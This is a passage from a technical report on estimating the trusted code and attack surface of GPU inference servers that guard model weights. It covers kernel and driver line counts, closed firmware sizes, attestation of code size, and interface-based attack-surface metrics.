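| Without NVIDIA's display module | About 2.35 million |
| With driver code for the installed GPU only | Needs a trial build |
| Code that runs while serving a model | Needs a trace |

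Linux has about 4.5 million lines of code specific to particular processor families. Tom's Hardware puts the x86 part at less than half a million, so building for x86 alone removes at least four million lines. The person building the kernel also sets many options, each of which includes a feature, leaves it out or builds it as a loadable module.

**Modules loaded.** General-purpose Linux distributions build many drivers as modules, most of which never load because the hardware isn't there. The only published estimates of the code that remains are rough ones from Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer. *Linux Kernel Security Demystified* (Kroah-Hartman, 2023) puts Linux 6.5 at 36.8 million lines and estimates that any one user needs 5% to 10% of them, or 1.8 million to 3.7 million. *Linus Torvalds & Greg Kroah-Hartman at Kubecon China 2024* (Borrelli, 2024), a set of notes on a talk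 the following year, gives separate figures of about 1.5 million lines for a server, 2 million for a laptop and 4 million for a phone. Neither set of slides explains the method, and the two sets of estimates agree only to within a factor of about two.

An owner can get a better figure by measuring the actual machine. The Linux kernel documentation's *How to quickly build a trimmed Linux kernel* recommends the command `make localmodconfig`, which produces a configuration limited to the modules loaded at that moment. The owner can then build from that configuration and count the files that the compiler opens. The full serving workload should be run before the command, which drops any driver that has not yet loaded.

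Counting only loaded modules can undercount the code exposed to attack. Linux can load some modules on request, for example when a program opens a type of network connection not used since the machine started. An attacker inside a container may be able to trigger this and then attack the newly loaded code. The count should therefore include modules on disk unless the owner has deleted them or blocked automatic loading.

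NVIDIA's GPU driver modules increase the 1.5 million lines of kernel code by more than half. A server without screens doesn't need the display module, but leaving it out removes only about 85,000 lines.

For an AMD server, the driver has to be added to Kroah-Hartman's figure of 1.5 million lines, which cannot include all of it because the driver's C files alone exceed that number. The total is about 7.5 million lines with the driver's headers, or 3.1 million without them. By these counts, an AMD server's kernel and driver are three times the size of an NVIDIA server's if AMD's headers are included, or about 30% larger if they are not. Even the 30% figure is not a like-for-like comparison, because NVIDIA's 935,000 lines include headers and NVIDIA has moved part of its driver's work into closed firmware.

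**The installed chip.** Both companies' drivers support many generations of GPU. NVIDIA's memory module, for example, has separate files for each generation from Maxwell (2014) to Blackwell (2024), and an H100 doesn't use the Blackwell files. No kernel configuration option cleanly separates the code for one chip, so someone has to do that by hand. The Glider team did so for a single Radeon card and reduced the original driver to 55,000 lines, or 34,000 without headers. That driver is from the Linux 3.2 era, and a current data-centre GPU surely needs more code. Still, the result suggests that the code for one chip may be a small fraction of a driver with millions of lines.

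The last reduction counts only the code that runs. It requires a trace, a recording of which kernel functions execute while the server does its normal work. The result depends heavily on the workload. *MultiK* (2019), which describes a system that gives each application its own cut-down kernel, reports that the web server Apache and the image editor ImageMagick have only about 20% of their kernel code in common. A trace from another kind of server would therefore be a poor guide to which code an inference server runs.

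A trace covers only what the server did during the recording. If a system call outside the trace has a flaw, an intruder who can make that call can still exploit it. The traced line count is therefore a fair measure of the trusted computing base only if the owner removes or blocks all the other code. Even then, as the MultiK paper acknowledges, a healthy program that takes an unusual path looks the same as a compromised one if the trace is incomplete.

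Building a kernel for one workload is practical. Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (*Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, 2013) automated the choice of kernel build options for particular servers and cut the kernel code exposed to attackers by roughly half or more.

### Beside small kernels and hypervisors

Some systems that do part of what Linux does are far smaller. A microkernel normally keeps only the most basic functions in privileged code and runs drivers as ordinary programs. The safeL4 microkernel has 11,688 lines. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (Drean, Jepsen and colleagues, 2024) describes a security monitor of fewer than 18,000 lines that runs with a hypervisor's privilege and isolates programs from the operating system.

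| System | Lines |
|---|---|
| safeL4 microkernel | 11,688 |
| Drean and colleagues' security monitor | Under 18,000 |
| NVIDIA's open modules | About 935,000 |
| Linux, as a server uses it | About 1.5 million |
| AMD's driver, C files only | About 1.6 million |
| AMD's driver, with headers | 6.05 million |
| Linux 7.0-rc1, whole tree | 39.2 million |

These figures come from different people who used different counting rules, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The systems also do different jobs. The monitor that Drean and colleagues built guarantees that a computation on encrypted data is correct, but it does not try to keep anything in main memory secret, so it would not protect a model's weights.

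Replacing Linux's 1.5 million lines with the 11,688 of the safeL4 microkernel would cut the total for kernel and NVIDIA driver from 2.4 million to about 950,000, a reduction of 60%. Almost everything left would be the GPU driver. A microkernel would run the driver as an ordinary program, which would stop it from interfering with the rest of the machine, but the driver would still control the GPU that holds the weights. It would therefore stay in the trusted computing base unless something else checked its work, as in Honeycomb. Developers would also have to port the driver to an operating system it was never written for. safeL4's published driver list includes a serial port and an SD card reader, which are far simpler devices than an H100.

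*safeL4* cautions that neither the source size nor the linked size it reports fully represents the trusted computing base, because the design also rests on assumptions that no line count includes. About 15% of the microkernel's lines are "unsafe" Rust, where the programmer takes over memory checks that the compiler would normally make. Linux is mostly C, which has no such checks, so the two kernels' line counts are not directly comparable.

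### Choosing a counting rule

Any line-counting rule can track how fast the kernel grows, as long as it stays the same. `wc -l` is crude, but it has no settings that people could configure differently.

A line count for planning a code review should cover the code in the files that the build compiles, including handwritten headers, plus comments if reviewers will read them. It should leave out generated register definitions, because a reviewer would check the generator or a sample of its output rather than read 4.4 million lines of constants.

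Estimating likely flaws or calculating vulnerabilities per line needs a similar count, but it should include every module that an attacker could cause to load. The count must also cover the same release and components as the list of flaws. Dividing AMD's vulnerabilities by 6 million lines instead of 1.6 million would make the driver look almost four times as safe.

A trace is the most useful tool for an owner deciding what to remove, because it identifies code that normal service never runs. Linked code size is the fairest of these measures for comparing two designs, since it ignores unused files and includes libraries. It requires building both systems in full with compatible tools, which may be why most papers still report source lines.

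In confidential computing mode, the guest kernel is the one to count. The weights' owner can trim it without the cloud provider's help, but the GPU driver has to stay and may well be the largest single piece of source code left.

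## Sizing closed firmware and binary libraries

A source-line count gives a size of zero to any component whose maker withholds the source, such as GSP firmware, the CUDA libraries, and most board firmware and BMC software. Most of these components exist as files, so an owner can measure them in bytes and convert the result into a rough line count.

### From a file to an instruction count

The procedure has six steps:

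1. Obtain the file.
2. Unpack it, if it arrives compressed or inside a larger update.
3. Separate the executable code from the data.
4. Set aside code meant for other chips.
5. Count the instructions with a disassembler, a program that turns machine code back into readable instructions.
6. Convert to source lines, using a ratio from a component that is available in both forms.

GSP firmware makes the early steps easy. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the driver installer puts it in the Linux firmware directory under names such as `gsp_tu10x.bin`. The file is in ELF, the standard format for Linux programs, and contains a table that lists its sections and their sizes. When it first appeared, in driver 465.19.01, a user on NVIDIA's forum opened it with an ordinary archive program and posted the table in the thread *Gsp.bin in the installer. what is?*. The sizes changed little by driver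 515.43.04:

| Part of the GSP file | 465.19.01 | 515.43.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Main executable section | 10.1 million bytes | 9.7 million bytes |
| Main data sections | 31.4 million bytes | 30.1 million bytes |
| Whole file | 41.7 million bytes | 40.1 million bytes |

Only about a quarter of the file is code. Excluding code for other chips barely changes that amount, because the sections labelled for particular GPU generations add up to about 0.1 million bytes in the later version. The rest of the code is in sections shared by all the generations. Some of it probably runs on only one kind of chip, but the section table doesn't show which parts.

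The GSP uses the RISC-V instruction set, in which most instructions are two or four bytes long. The 9.7 million bytes of code therefore hold between 2.4 million and 4.9 million instructions, and a disassembler would give the exact number.

The last step would be far more accurate if we knew which source line produced each instruction. A compiler can record this, but NVIDIA strips the information from the file. Starynkevitch (2004), in *Any way for Finding out LOC(lines of code) from a Binary file*, doubted that anyone could learn much from a line estimate made without it. He was answering a question about a large application, and objected mainly that source size is a poor guide to development cost. For an inventory of trusted code, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is still more useful than recording zero lines.

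### Calibrating on the open driver

NVIDIA's open kernel driver is good for calibration because the same company wrote it for the same hardware. NVIDIA's *Linux, Solaris, and FreeBSD driver 515.43.04* announced the first publication of the driver's source code. That release's installer also includes a compiled copy, whose core file, `nv-kernel.o_binary`, is 6.3 MB.

The matching line count is harder to determine. The usual figure of 935,000 lines for the open driver covers all five modules, and much of that code compiles into other files. *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis* gives at least 500,000 lines for the core and at least 150,000 for shared libraries, some of which go into the core file. The core file therefore comes from roughly 500,000 to 650,000 lines, which gives 10 to 13 bytes per line. Dividing 6.3 MB by all 935,000 lines would give fewer than 7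 bytes per line and inflate every later estimate by half or more.

The breakdown may also describe a 2025 version of the driver rather than the 2022 release that the file size comes from. If so, the 2022 driver probably had fewer lines, so the true ratio would be higher.

The ratio needs two more corrections before it can be applied to the firmware. The 6.3 MB includes data and symbol tables as well as code, while the 9.7 million bytes of GSP firmware are code alone. The calculation below assumes that code makes up between half and all of the driver's core file. The driver is also compiled for x86, and the same source can compile to more or fewer bytes on RISC-V, so it is reasonable to allow for a 25% difference in either direction.

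| Step | Fewest lines | Most lines |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes in the driver's core file per source line | 13 | 10 |
| Share of that file that is code | 100% | 50% |
| Bytes of x86 code per line | 13 | 5 |
| Bytes of RISC-V code per line | 16 | 4 |
| Lines equivalent to 9.7 million bytes | 600,000 | 2.4 million |

The GSP firmware of 2022 was therefore equivalent to about 1.2 million lines, give or take a factor of two, counted as in the open driver, with headers included. Skipping the third step and converting the whole 40-million-byte file would give 3 million to 4 million lines.

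Even this range may be too narrow. NVIDIA's display module is also available as both a 1.8 MB binary and at least 85,000 lines of source code. That is 21 bytes per line if the module uses none of the shared libraries, and 8 if it uses all of them. These ratios give an estimate of 0.4 million to about 3 million lines for the firmware.

An owner can narrow the range with little effort. The standard `size` command shows how much of the driver's core file is code, which removes the largest assumption in the table. Compiling the open source code for RISC-V, if the owner can get it to build, would remove another assumption.

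The firmware's 30 million bytes of data may include programs for other control processors on the GPU, packed in a form that the section table doesn't label as code. If so, the estimate is too low, and better calibration cannot fix the error.

The kernel and driver on the bare-metal NVIDIA server discussed earlier came to about 2.4 million lines. Adding the GSP firmware brings the total to somewhere between 3.0 million and 4.8 million, an increase of 25% to 100%.

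Another option is to leave all sizes in bytes. Lind and Heldal, in *On the relationship between functional size and software code size*, report that in earlier experiments on car software from General Motors, the size of the compiled code correlated strongly with a standard measure of how much the software does. Bytes are therefore a reasonable measure of code size, and open components are easy to compile and measure the same way. But defect rates, such as Kauer's one per thousand lines, are usually stated per line, so anyone who wants to use them has to convert bytes to lines.

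### What the published sizes cover

The best-known figure for the size of GSP firmware is 62 MB, from Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. NVIDIA added the files to linux-firmware, the shared collection from which Linux distributions take their firmware, for Nouveau, a community-written driver for NVIDIA cards. Phoronix compares them with AMD's folder in the same collection, which was about 80 MB.

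Neither number describes one server. The 62 MB covers three generations of GPU, sold as the GeForce RTX 20, 30 and 40 series, and a machine loads only the file for its own chip. The known-file database metalookup lists the RTX 20 file from a closely related driver release at 23.7 MB. The H100 belongs to a different generation, Hopper, which Nouveau's developers added later with firmware version 570.144. Tabi (2025) helped others test that series of changes in *add support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*.

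AMD's 80 MB covers more than a decade of graphics cards as well as its data-centre accelerators. Arch Linux's *Consider splitting linux-firmware further*, a request to split up the collection, describes the folder as holding firmware for various GPUs and hardware blocks, with several versions of each. AMD's total is larger than NVIDIA's 62 MB, but that doesn't mean its GPUs need more firmware, and a single AMD chip could easily need less than a single NVIDIA chip.

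Package sizes also depend on compression. AMD's firmware takes up 91 MiB in Arch Linux ARM's *linux-firmware-amdgpu 20260916-1* (2026) but only 26 MB in CachyOS's *linux-firmware-amdgpu* from a year earlier. CachyOS's package is smaller mainly because it uses the build from Arch Linux, which has compressed its firmware files since 2022.

Compression can also make NVIDIA's firmware seem to shrink. Arch Linux ARM's *linux-firmware-nvidia 20251021-1* (2025) takes up 153 MiB when installed, while Arch Linux's *linux-firmware-nvidia 20261124-1* (2026) takes up 104 MB. The newer package's download is 99.3 MB, almost as large as its installed size, which suggests that its files are already compressed.

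Comparing packages from a single distributor is fairer. Debian's GSP firmware package has an installed size of 60.7 MB for driver 550.163.01 and 103 MB for driver 580.142, an increase of 70%. The firmware on any one GPU may still not have grown that much, because the newer driver also supports newer chips.

### The 44 MB and 6.3 MB kernel objects

In release 515.43.04, the core file of NVIDIA's proprietary kernel driver was 44 MB, seven times the size of the open version's 6.3 MB, although the two share the same source. This difference does not mean that choosing the open version removes six-sevenths of the driver from the trusted computing base.

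It doesn't, because the proprietary file contains several things that the open version either keeps elsewhere or doesn't support:

- It can run a GPU without the GSP, so it includes the functions that the open version leaves to GSP firmware.
- It supports GPUs from before the RTX 20 generation, which have no GSP.
- It carries firmware for other control processors on the GPU, which is not host code at all.

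File sizes alone cannot show how much each of these contributes to the gap. Using the ratio above to convert the missing 38 MB into lines of code would also be unreliable, because embedded firmware would distort the result.

It is probably a coincidence that the open version's 6.3 MB and the 39 MB GSP file of the same release add up to 45 MB, almost exactly the size of the proprietary file. Three-quarters of the GSP file is data, and the proprietary file contains code for old chips that the GSP firmware does not need.

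The gap shows that the open version puts much less material in the host kernel, where a flaw can give an attacker control of the whole machine. The owner can also read the source of what remains. These advantages are smaller for the weights, because the GSP can read the weights in GPU memory.

An owner can turn the GSP off with a setting in the proprietary driver, but this moves the work back into closed code on the host. The open version of the driver cannot run without the GSP, and according to NVIDIA, confidential computing works only with the open version. A server that uses confidential computing must therefore trust the GSP firmware.

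### Moving driver code into firmware

NVIDIA has been shifting work from the driver to the GSP for several years. Its documentation for driver 550.78 stated that only "a few select products" used the GSP by default and that more would follow. By driver 575.64, every GPU that supported the GSP used it by default. NVIDIA says it made this change for performance, because a processor inside the GPU can reach the hardware faster than the host can.

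NVIDIA calls the main body of its driver the Resource Manager. Phoronix reproduces the note that accompanied the 62 MB of firmware, in which the company describes the Resource Manager as split between the host and the GSP. The host part sends a request, and Gu and colleagues observed the GSP returning a status and reporting GPU events through shared memory. A function moved from the host to the GSP disappears from the public source but still runs with access to the GPU.

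If NVIDIA moves 100,000 lines of the driver into firmware, a count of public source falls by 100,000 lines. The trusted computing base stays the same size or grows slightly, because the driver and firmware now both need code to exchange messages.

Nova, a new Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs, is designed around this arrangement. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* presents Nova as the successor to Nouveau for GPUs that have a GSP. Nouveau's developers had to reverse engineer much of the hardware's behaviour. Most of that detail is now in GSP firmware, so a driver written only for GSP hardware can be far simpler. Nova's two parts are Nova-Core, which starts the GSP and exchanges messages with it, and Nova-DRM, which provides applications with Linux's standard graphics interfaces.

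In October 2026, the directory in Nova-Core that handles the GSP had about 6,500 lines, including comments and blanks. Even if the finished driver is ten times that size, it will be far smaller than NVIDIA's 935,000 lines, but it will still need NVIDIA's firmware, which is equivalent to perhaps a million lines or more. An inventory that replaced 935,000 with 65,000 and left out the firmware would report a 93% reduction, most of which would disappear if the firmware were counted both before and after.

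Nova does have security benefits. Its developers write it in Rust, which prevents many memory errors that C allows, and it runs less code on the host, so less can crash there. Rust for Linux makes this point about servers that divide a GPU among virtual machines, where a crash on the host is much worse than a crash in one guest. If the GSP cannot freely reach host memory, a flaw in its firmware may also do less damage than the same flaw in the kernel.

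None of this protects weights from the firmware, and the owner is worse off when a flaw needs fixing. Anyone can fix an open driver and rebuild it, but once the flawed function moves into signed firmware, only NVIDIA can fix it. The driver may also have to change before it can use the fixed firmware, because NVIDIA doesn't keep the interface stable between releases. In *gpu*, a patch for Nova-Core, Popple planned to support only firmware version 570.144 at first and to move later to an interface not tied to one release.

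Nova is still under development. Krummrich and Hubbard (2026) presented its status and roadmap in *Nova*, a conference talk from October. For now, it is relevant to an inference server mainly as a warning about line counts.

### CUDA's libraries

The user-mode driver remains closed even with the open kernel modules. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the user-space components are identical in both versions.

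The ratio of 10 to 13 bytes per line does not work for much of CUDA, because dividing a library's file size by it would count the same source many times. A matrix arithmetic library contains ordinary host code and GPU programs, and the GPU programs are often compiled separately for several generations of chip. One source routine may also be compiled into many variants, each tuned to a particular number format or matrix size.

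An owner should therefore first separate the GPU programs from the host code. NVIDIA's `cuobjdump` tool lists the GPU programs in a library by GPU generation, so the owner can exclude those for chips the server doesn't have. The remaining GPU programs still belong in the trusted computing base, because they run in the same memory as the weights. Reporting their size in bytes is better than converting it to lines of code. The owner can convert the host code to lines in the same way as GSP firmware, but with a wider error range, since much of it is C++ and may compile quite differently from a kernel driver in C.

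Many of the installed files may never run. *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable* (2022) identifies the files that workloads in machine learning containers do not need. In every container, packages that were at least 90% unneeded accounted for at least 32% of the waste. Containers differed in how much they used cuDNN, NVIDIA's neural network library. In one, the workload mostly used a file that is a thin layer for passing calls to the rest of the library, while other containers used a larger fraction of the library.

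As with unused kernel modules, unneeded libraries leave the trusted base only when the owner deletes them from the container.

### Board firmware, the BMC and code with no file

Server makers publish updates for board firmware, and an update usually contains most of what the board runs, but unpacking it is difficult. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) shows how to do so for the security processor in AMD's EPYC server chips. Ordinary board updates include this processor's firmware as a series of components, each beginning with a descriptive header. Only one component, a small operating system, contains code with full privilege on the security processor. Another implements SEV, AMD's system for encrypting virtual machines.

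The researchers also published a tool that lists the components. It can compare the list with a recording of what the processor reads from the board's flash chip, captured by an instrument attached to the wires. The comparison shows which components the machine actually loads at start-up, and so which ones to count.

The BMC needs a different approach, because its firmware often includes a complete Linux system with a web server and remote-control programs. After unpacking the update, an owner can identify the open-source packages by name and version and count their published source. The owner then needs to estimate source size from bytes only for the maker's own programs. The uncompressed size of the whole image is a poor measure of code size, since it includes web pages, fonts and other data.

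Some code never appears in a file that the owner can open, such as the read-only boot code in the GPU's Foundation Security Processor and in the security processors of server CPUs. CPUs also contain microcode, low-level instructions that control how the processor carries out ordinary ones. The original microcode is in the chip itself. Makers typically encrypt the updates they distribute, so an owner can measure an update's length but not separate its code from its data.

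Boot code of this kind is probably small, since on-chip memory is expensive. It is still important because it checks everything that loads afterwards, and the maker cannot replace it once the chip has left the factory. An inventory should list such components with their size marked as unknown. Leaving them out would treat their size as zero, as happens to GSP firmware in a source-line count.

### Reporting size in an attestation

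A machine could report the size of its own trusted computing base. In an Intel patent application, *Attestation With A Quantified Trusted Computing Base*, Smith and Middleton (2022) propose adding a running total of code size to the evidence a machine sends to a verifier. The US patent office granted the patent in August 2023, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2023*.

The proposal builds on DICE, an industry standard in which each layer of software measures the next as the machine starts. At layer *n*, the machine combines the previous layer's identifier with the new code and hashes the result:

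CDI*ₙ* = hash(CDI*ₙ₋₁* ‖ code*ₙ*)

Here CDI stands for compound device identifier, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Because each identifier depends on the one before, changing any layer changes all the later identifiers. Smith and Middleton add a second value that accumulates alongside it:

S*ₙ* = S*ₙ₋₁* + size(code*ₙ*)

A machine that starts a 1 MB loader, a 12 MB kernel and a 6 MB driver would report running totals of 1, 13 and 19 MB. This adds negligible work because the machine already tracks how many bytes it hashes. The basic design keeps the total out of the hash to remain compatible with DICE, so existing identifiers don't change. The verifier can apply a policy to the total, such as refusing to release a key to a machine that exceeds a limit.

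A processor that adds up the bytes of loaded software can measure closed code as easily as open code because it doesn't need the source, which is the method's most useful feature for an inference server. The total would also include only the software that actually loaded, which avoids the arguments about whether to count headers and unused drivers.

But a verifier who recognises a component's hash can already look up its size, so the total size adds information mainly when the verifier has no copy of the component. The total also covers only code that the machine measures, so it omits boot code in read-only memory and any driver that a script installs after the last measurement.

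Smith and Middleton allow for versions that include data and settings in the total. Counted that way, the 2022 GSP file would add 40 million bytes, while its code alone would add fewer than 10 million. A maker could lower the total by compressing a component before the machine measures it or, if the verifier checks only the processor's report, by moving functions from the driver to the GPU. A limit on total size would therefore need to define what counts as code and add the GPU's total to the processor's.

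## Counting the interfaces an attacker can reach

Lines and bytes measure how much code an owner has to trust, but they don't distinguish a function that any program can call from one that runs once at start-up. The main alternative is to count the points where an attacker can send input to a component and weight each one by what it exposes.

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, proposed counting attack opportunities instead of bugs or vulnerability reports. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) reports that the team listed twenty Windows features that attackers often used, such as open network sockets and guest accounts, gave each a weight, and added up the results for seven versions of Windows. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest total, and the totals broadly matched the versions' reputations for security. But the weights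 came from people who knew Windows well. When Manadhata and Wing tried the method on Linux, they found no systematic way to choose weights, so they weighted every feature equally.

### Methods, channels and data items

Manadhata and Wing then defined the attack surface in terms that apply to any software. It has three parts:

- Methods are functions that receive data from outside the system or send data out, including those that get outside data second-hand from another function.
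- Channels are the means of connecting to the system, such as network sockets.
- Untrusted data items are files and other stored data that both the system and an attacker can use.

Each item contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights a caller must have. A channel's damage potential depends on its protocol, and a data item's depends on its type. Adding up the contributions gives separate totals for methods, channels and data items.

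A hypothetical GPU driver offers 50 calls, 40 open to any program and 10 only to an administrator. Each call scores 5 for damage because it runs with kernel privilege. A call scores 1 for effort if any program can use it and 5 if it needs administrator rights. The driver also has two device files as channels, one open to all and one restricted, and a settings file that only an administrator can change. The table shows what happens if the developers restrict 30 of the open calls to administrators.

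| Part | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 40 × 5/1 + 10 × 5/5 = 210 | 10 × 5/1 + 40 × 5/5 = 90 |
| Channels (damage score 2) | 2/1 + 2/5 = 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Data items (damage score 1) | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.2 |

The driver still has 50 calls, but its total for methods falls by 57%. That percentage depends heavily on the scores. If administrator rights scored 2 for effort instead of 5, the total would fall from 225 to 150, a drop of only 33%. The definition requires the assessor to rank privileges and access rights. The ranking is usually easy to defend, but the scores given to each rank are a matter of judgement.

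Manadhata and Wing also prove a result that doesn't depend on scores. If one system has every entry point, channel and data item of a similar system, plus at least one more, it is open to every potential attack on the other system and to some additional ones. Removing a call from a driver therefore always shrinks its attack surface, but swapping one call for another may not.

They compare only similar systems, such as two versions of one program. They also caution that a large attack surface doesn't imply many vulnerabilities. It means an attacker can probably exploit any vulnerabilities with less effort and do more damage.

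### Reachable code in the Linux kernel

Kurmus and colleagues combined the two approaches by measuring how much code lies behind the entry points. Their method starts from a call graph, a map of which functions in a program can call which others:

1. Mark the entry functions, which the attacker can call directly. For an ordinary program attacking the kernel, these are the system calls.
2. Mark the barrier functions, which stop the attacker from going further. These include functions that check for administrator rights and modules that the attacker cannot cause to load.
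3. Delete the barriers from the graph and keep every function that a chain of calls from an entry function can still reach.
4. Add up the lines in those functions.

They applied this to the kernel that Ubuntu shipped in 2012 and to a version tailored to one web server.

| Lines of code | Ubuntu's kernel | Tailored kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Whole compiled kernel, with its modules | 6,080,858 | 895,513 |
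| Reachable by an unprivileged program | 2,403,022 | 425,361 |

An unprivileged attacker could reach 40% of the code in Ubuntu's kernel. Tailoring the kernel removed 82% of those lines, leaving 7% of the kernel's original code within reach.

There is some evidence that vulnerabilities are more common in reachable code. Kurmus and colleagues identified 848 functions in Ubuntu's kernel that developers had changed to fix a recorded vulnerability, and 485 of them were reachable. Per line of code, these functions were about twice as common in the reachable code as in the rest. However, researchers look harder for flaws in code that attackers can reach, so the difference in actual flaws may be smaller.

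The call graph can contain paths that no input will make the kernel follow, so the method can overcount. It can also miss paths, because kernel code often chooses which function to call only while running. The team merged the results of two analysis tools to find more of these calls.

For an inference server, the larger limitation is that the method assumes the hardware and firmware are trustworthy. The graph ends where the driver passes work to the GPU, so it leaves out the GSP firmware, which is equivalent to perhaps a million lines of code. Extending the graph into the firmware would require reconstructing the firmware's calls from machine code.

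### Three interfaces to an accelerator

The relevant interfaces depend on where the attacker starts. A remote user can reach only the serving program's request interface. An attacker who takes over the serving program can read the weights without exploiting a flaw in the driver. The driver's interface matters more when the attacker controls another program on the machine, such as a monitoring tool or another customer's container. The firmware and register interfaces also matter when the attacker controls the host.

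**System calls into the driver.** On Linux, programs reach a GPU driver mainly through `ioctl`, a general-purpose system call for devices. The program passes a request number, which selects a function in the driver, and usually a pointer to a block of data. An assessor should count request numbers rather than system calls, because `ioctl` is a single system call however many functions the driver offers through it. *Glider* reports 56 calls for a Radeon driver and 68 for an Intel one, after its developers removed code for other chips. It also gives about 70 for Windows's display driver model and about 40 for Arm's Mali drivers on Linux.

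**Messages from the driver to the firmware.** Gu and colleagues intercepted the commands that NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver sent to the GSP on an H100. To decode the log, they extracted the codes for 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's software development kit. This count of published types doesn't show how many the driver used during the test, and the firmware may accept others that the kit doesn't list.

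In confidential computing mode, the driver encrypts each command's contents, so the host cannot forge a valid command without the key. An attacker who controls the guest kernel can send any command the firmware accepts, but can also read any weights in the guest's memory without sending one. An ordinary program reaches the firmware only indirectly, when the driver turns its request into a command. The most useful measure of what an attacker running such a program can reach would be the number of command types that an unprivileged request can trigger, but the total of 1,588 doesn't separate those from the rest.

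**Register windows.** The host can also address the GPU's control registers through a 16 MB window on the PCIe link. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole window four bytes at a time, as a hostile administrator might. They ran it with confidential computing off and then on, making about 4.2 million reads each time.

| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
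| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| Error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Turning on confidential computing reduced the number of readable non-zero fields from about 333,000 to 1,042, a factor of about 320. The error codes nearly disappeared too, because the GPU's firewall returns zero for a blocked register, so an attacker can't easily tell a blocked register from one that doesn't exist.

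The measurement has the same ambiguity, because a zero may mean that the firewall blocked the read, that no register exists at that address, or that an accessible register held zero at the time. The scan tested only reads, so it would miss a register that accepts writes but returns zero. The count of 1,042 fields is therefore best treated as a minimum for what the host can still reach. NVIDIA doesn't publish what most of these fields do, and Gu and colleagues call on the company to explain why they need to stay accessible.

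### Fewer calls, but much of the code remains

Counting calls and counting lines can give very different impressions of the same change. A conventional GPU driver manages the GPU's memory and work for applications and isolates the applications from one another. *Glider* moves most of the management into a library inside each application and leaves the isolation in the kernel. The library can stay outside the trusted code because the kernel and hardware prevent it from touching another application's resources.

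| Driver | Measure | Conventional | Glider | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon | Lines | 55,000 | 36,000 | 35% |
| Radeon | Calls | 56 | 9 | 84% |
| Intel | Lines | 39,000 | 24,000 | 38% |
| Intel | Calls | 68 | 7 | 90% |

Leaving out header files raises the reductions in lines to 47% and 43%, still far below the reductions in calls.

The gap arises partly because much of the code that stays in the kernel has few entry points. Display code makes up about half of the trusted lines in both redesigned drivers. It stays in the kernel because changing a screen's resolution requires setting voltages, frequencies and clocks on the GPU, and the developers could not be sure that untrusted programs would do this safely. Applications use this code through a single call, `set_mode`. Removing it from a server without a screen would cut about half of the trusted lines but only one call.

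The reduction from 56 calls to nine probably overstates the security benefit, because some of Glider's calls are more powerful than the ones they replaced. Its `access_register` call lets applications read and write any GPU register on an approved list, whereas the conventional Radeon driver never let them access registers. Since the nine calls are not a subset of the original 56, Manadhata and Wing's proof doesn't show that the new attack surface is smaller.

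Glider also lets applications write GPU instructions into memory that the GPU reads directly. The conventional driver checked those instructions first and rejected any that used certain high register numbers. Glider's developers found no such registers in AMD's reference guide, concluded that the check only caught programming mistakes, and left it out. Restoring it would add a few thousand lines to the kernel without changing the number of calls, but the larger kernel would be safer if the developers were wrong about the check's purpose.

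### Changing the driver's privilege

A driver can also become less dangerous without getting smaller. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) moves a driver for Arm's Mali GPUs out of the operating-system kernel and runs it as an ordinary process. Applications send this process messages containing the same request numbers and data they previously passed through `ioctl`.

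Some of the driver's work had to stay in the kernel. The GPU's page tables determine which memory the GPU can access, so a hostile driver that controlled them could give the GPU access to another program's memory and run a GPU program to copy it. The researchers therefore put the page-table code in a separate kernel component and propose that the operating system's vendor check it. The GPU also needs a fast response when it signals the processor, so small sandboxed handlers in the kernel respond and pass the remaining work to the driver process.

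The team built a second version with CHERI, processor extensions that check the bounds and permissions of every pointer in hardware. These checks let the driver and its applications share one address space without being able to read each other's data, which reduces the overhead of switching between them.

| Increase in running time | Ordinary process | With CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing tasks, average | 7.9% | 6% |
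| Computing tasks, worst case | 48.2% | 36.6% |
| Graphics tasks, average | 5.5% | 5% |
| Graphics tasks, worst case | 12.6% | 11.2% |

Most of the overhead comes when an application submits work to the GPU, so programs that submit many short jobs slow down most. An inference server's overhead would depend on how often its serving program submits work. The tests are a weak guide to the overhead on an H100 because they used a mobile GPU on a prototype Arm machine with only one processor core enabled, and none of them ran a language model.

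Moving the hypothetical driver out of the kernel and into an ordinary process lowers its ratio of damage to effort. If an ordinary process scores 2 for damage instead of the kernel's 5, the driver's total for methods falls from 210 to 84. Counting lines or calls would not show this improvement, because the driver stays about the same size and the kernel needs new calls so that the driver process can use its services.

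That lower score is reasonable if the owner wants to protect the whole machine, but not if the aim is to keep the weights secret, because the relocated driver still controls the GPU that holds them, as with a microkernel. An owner protecting weights should score damage by access to the weights, and on that scale the driver would score about the same in either place. Moving it would still help protect data belonging to programs that don't use the GPU.

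### Complexity behind one call, and shared memory

Interface counts don't measure how complicated each entry point is. A call that returns the GPU's model number and one that submits a GPU program each count as one interface, although the second takes an entire program as input. Measuring reachable code partly corrects for this by adding up the kernel functions each call can reach, but it doesn't cover what happens on the GPU.

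Registers vary just as widely in how much they help an attacker. Metzger and colleagues note that early NVIDIA GPUs had several indirect routes to registers and video memory, so an attacker could get around a block on the direct route. Attackers have also found an exposed debugging interface in the registers of Apple's GPUs. One of the 1,042 fields still readable on the H100 could therefore matter more than all the others combined.

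Shared memory is harder to count because either side can change its contents without making a call. Gu and colleagues examined six data paths through the staging buffers of confidential computing mode, which the host can read and write, and found several exposures that a count of command types would miss:

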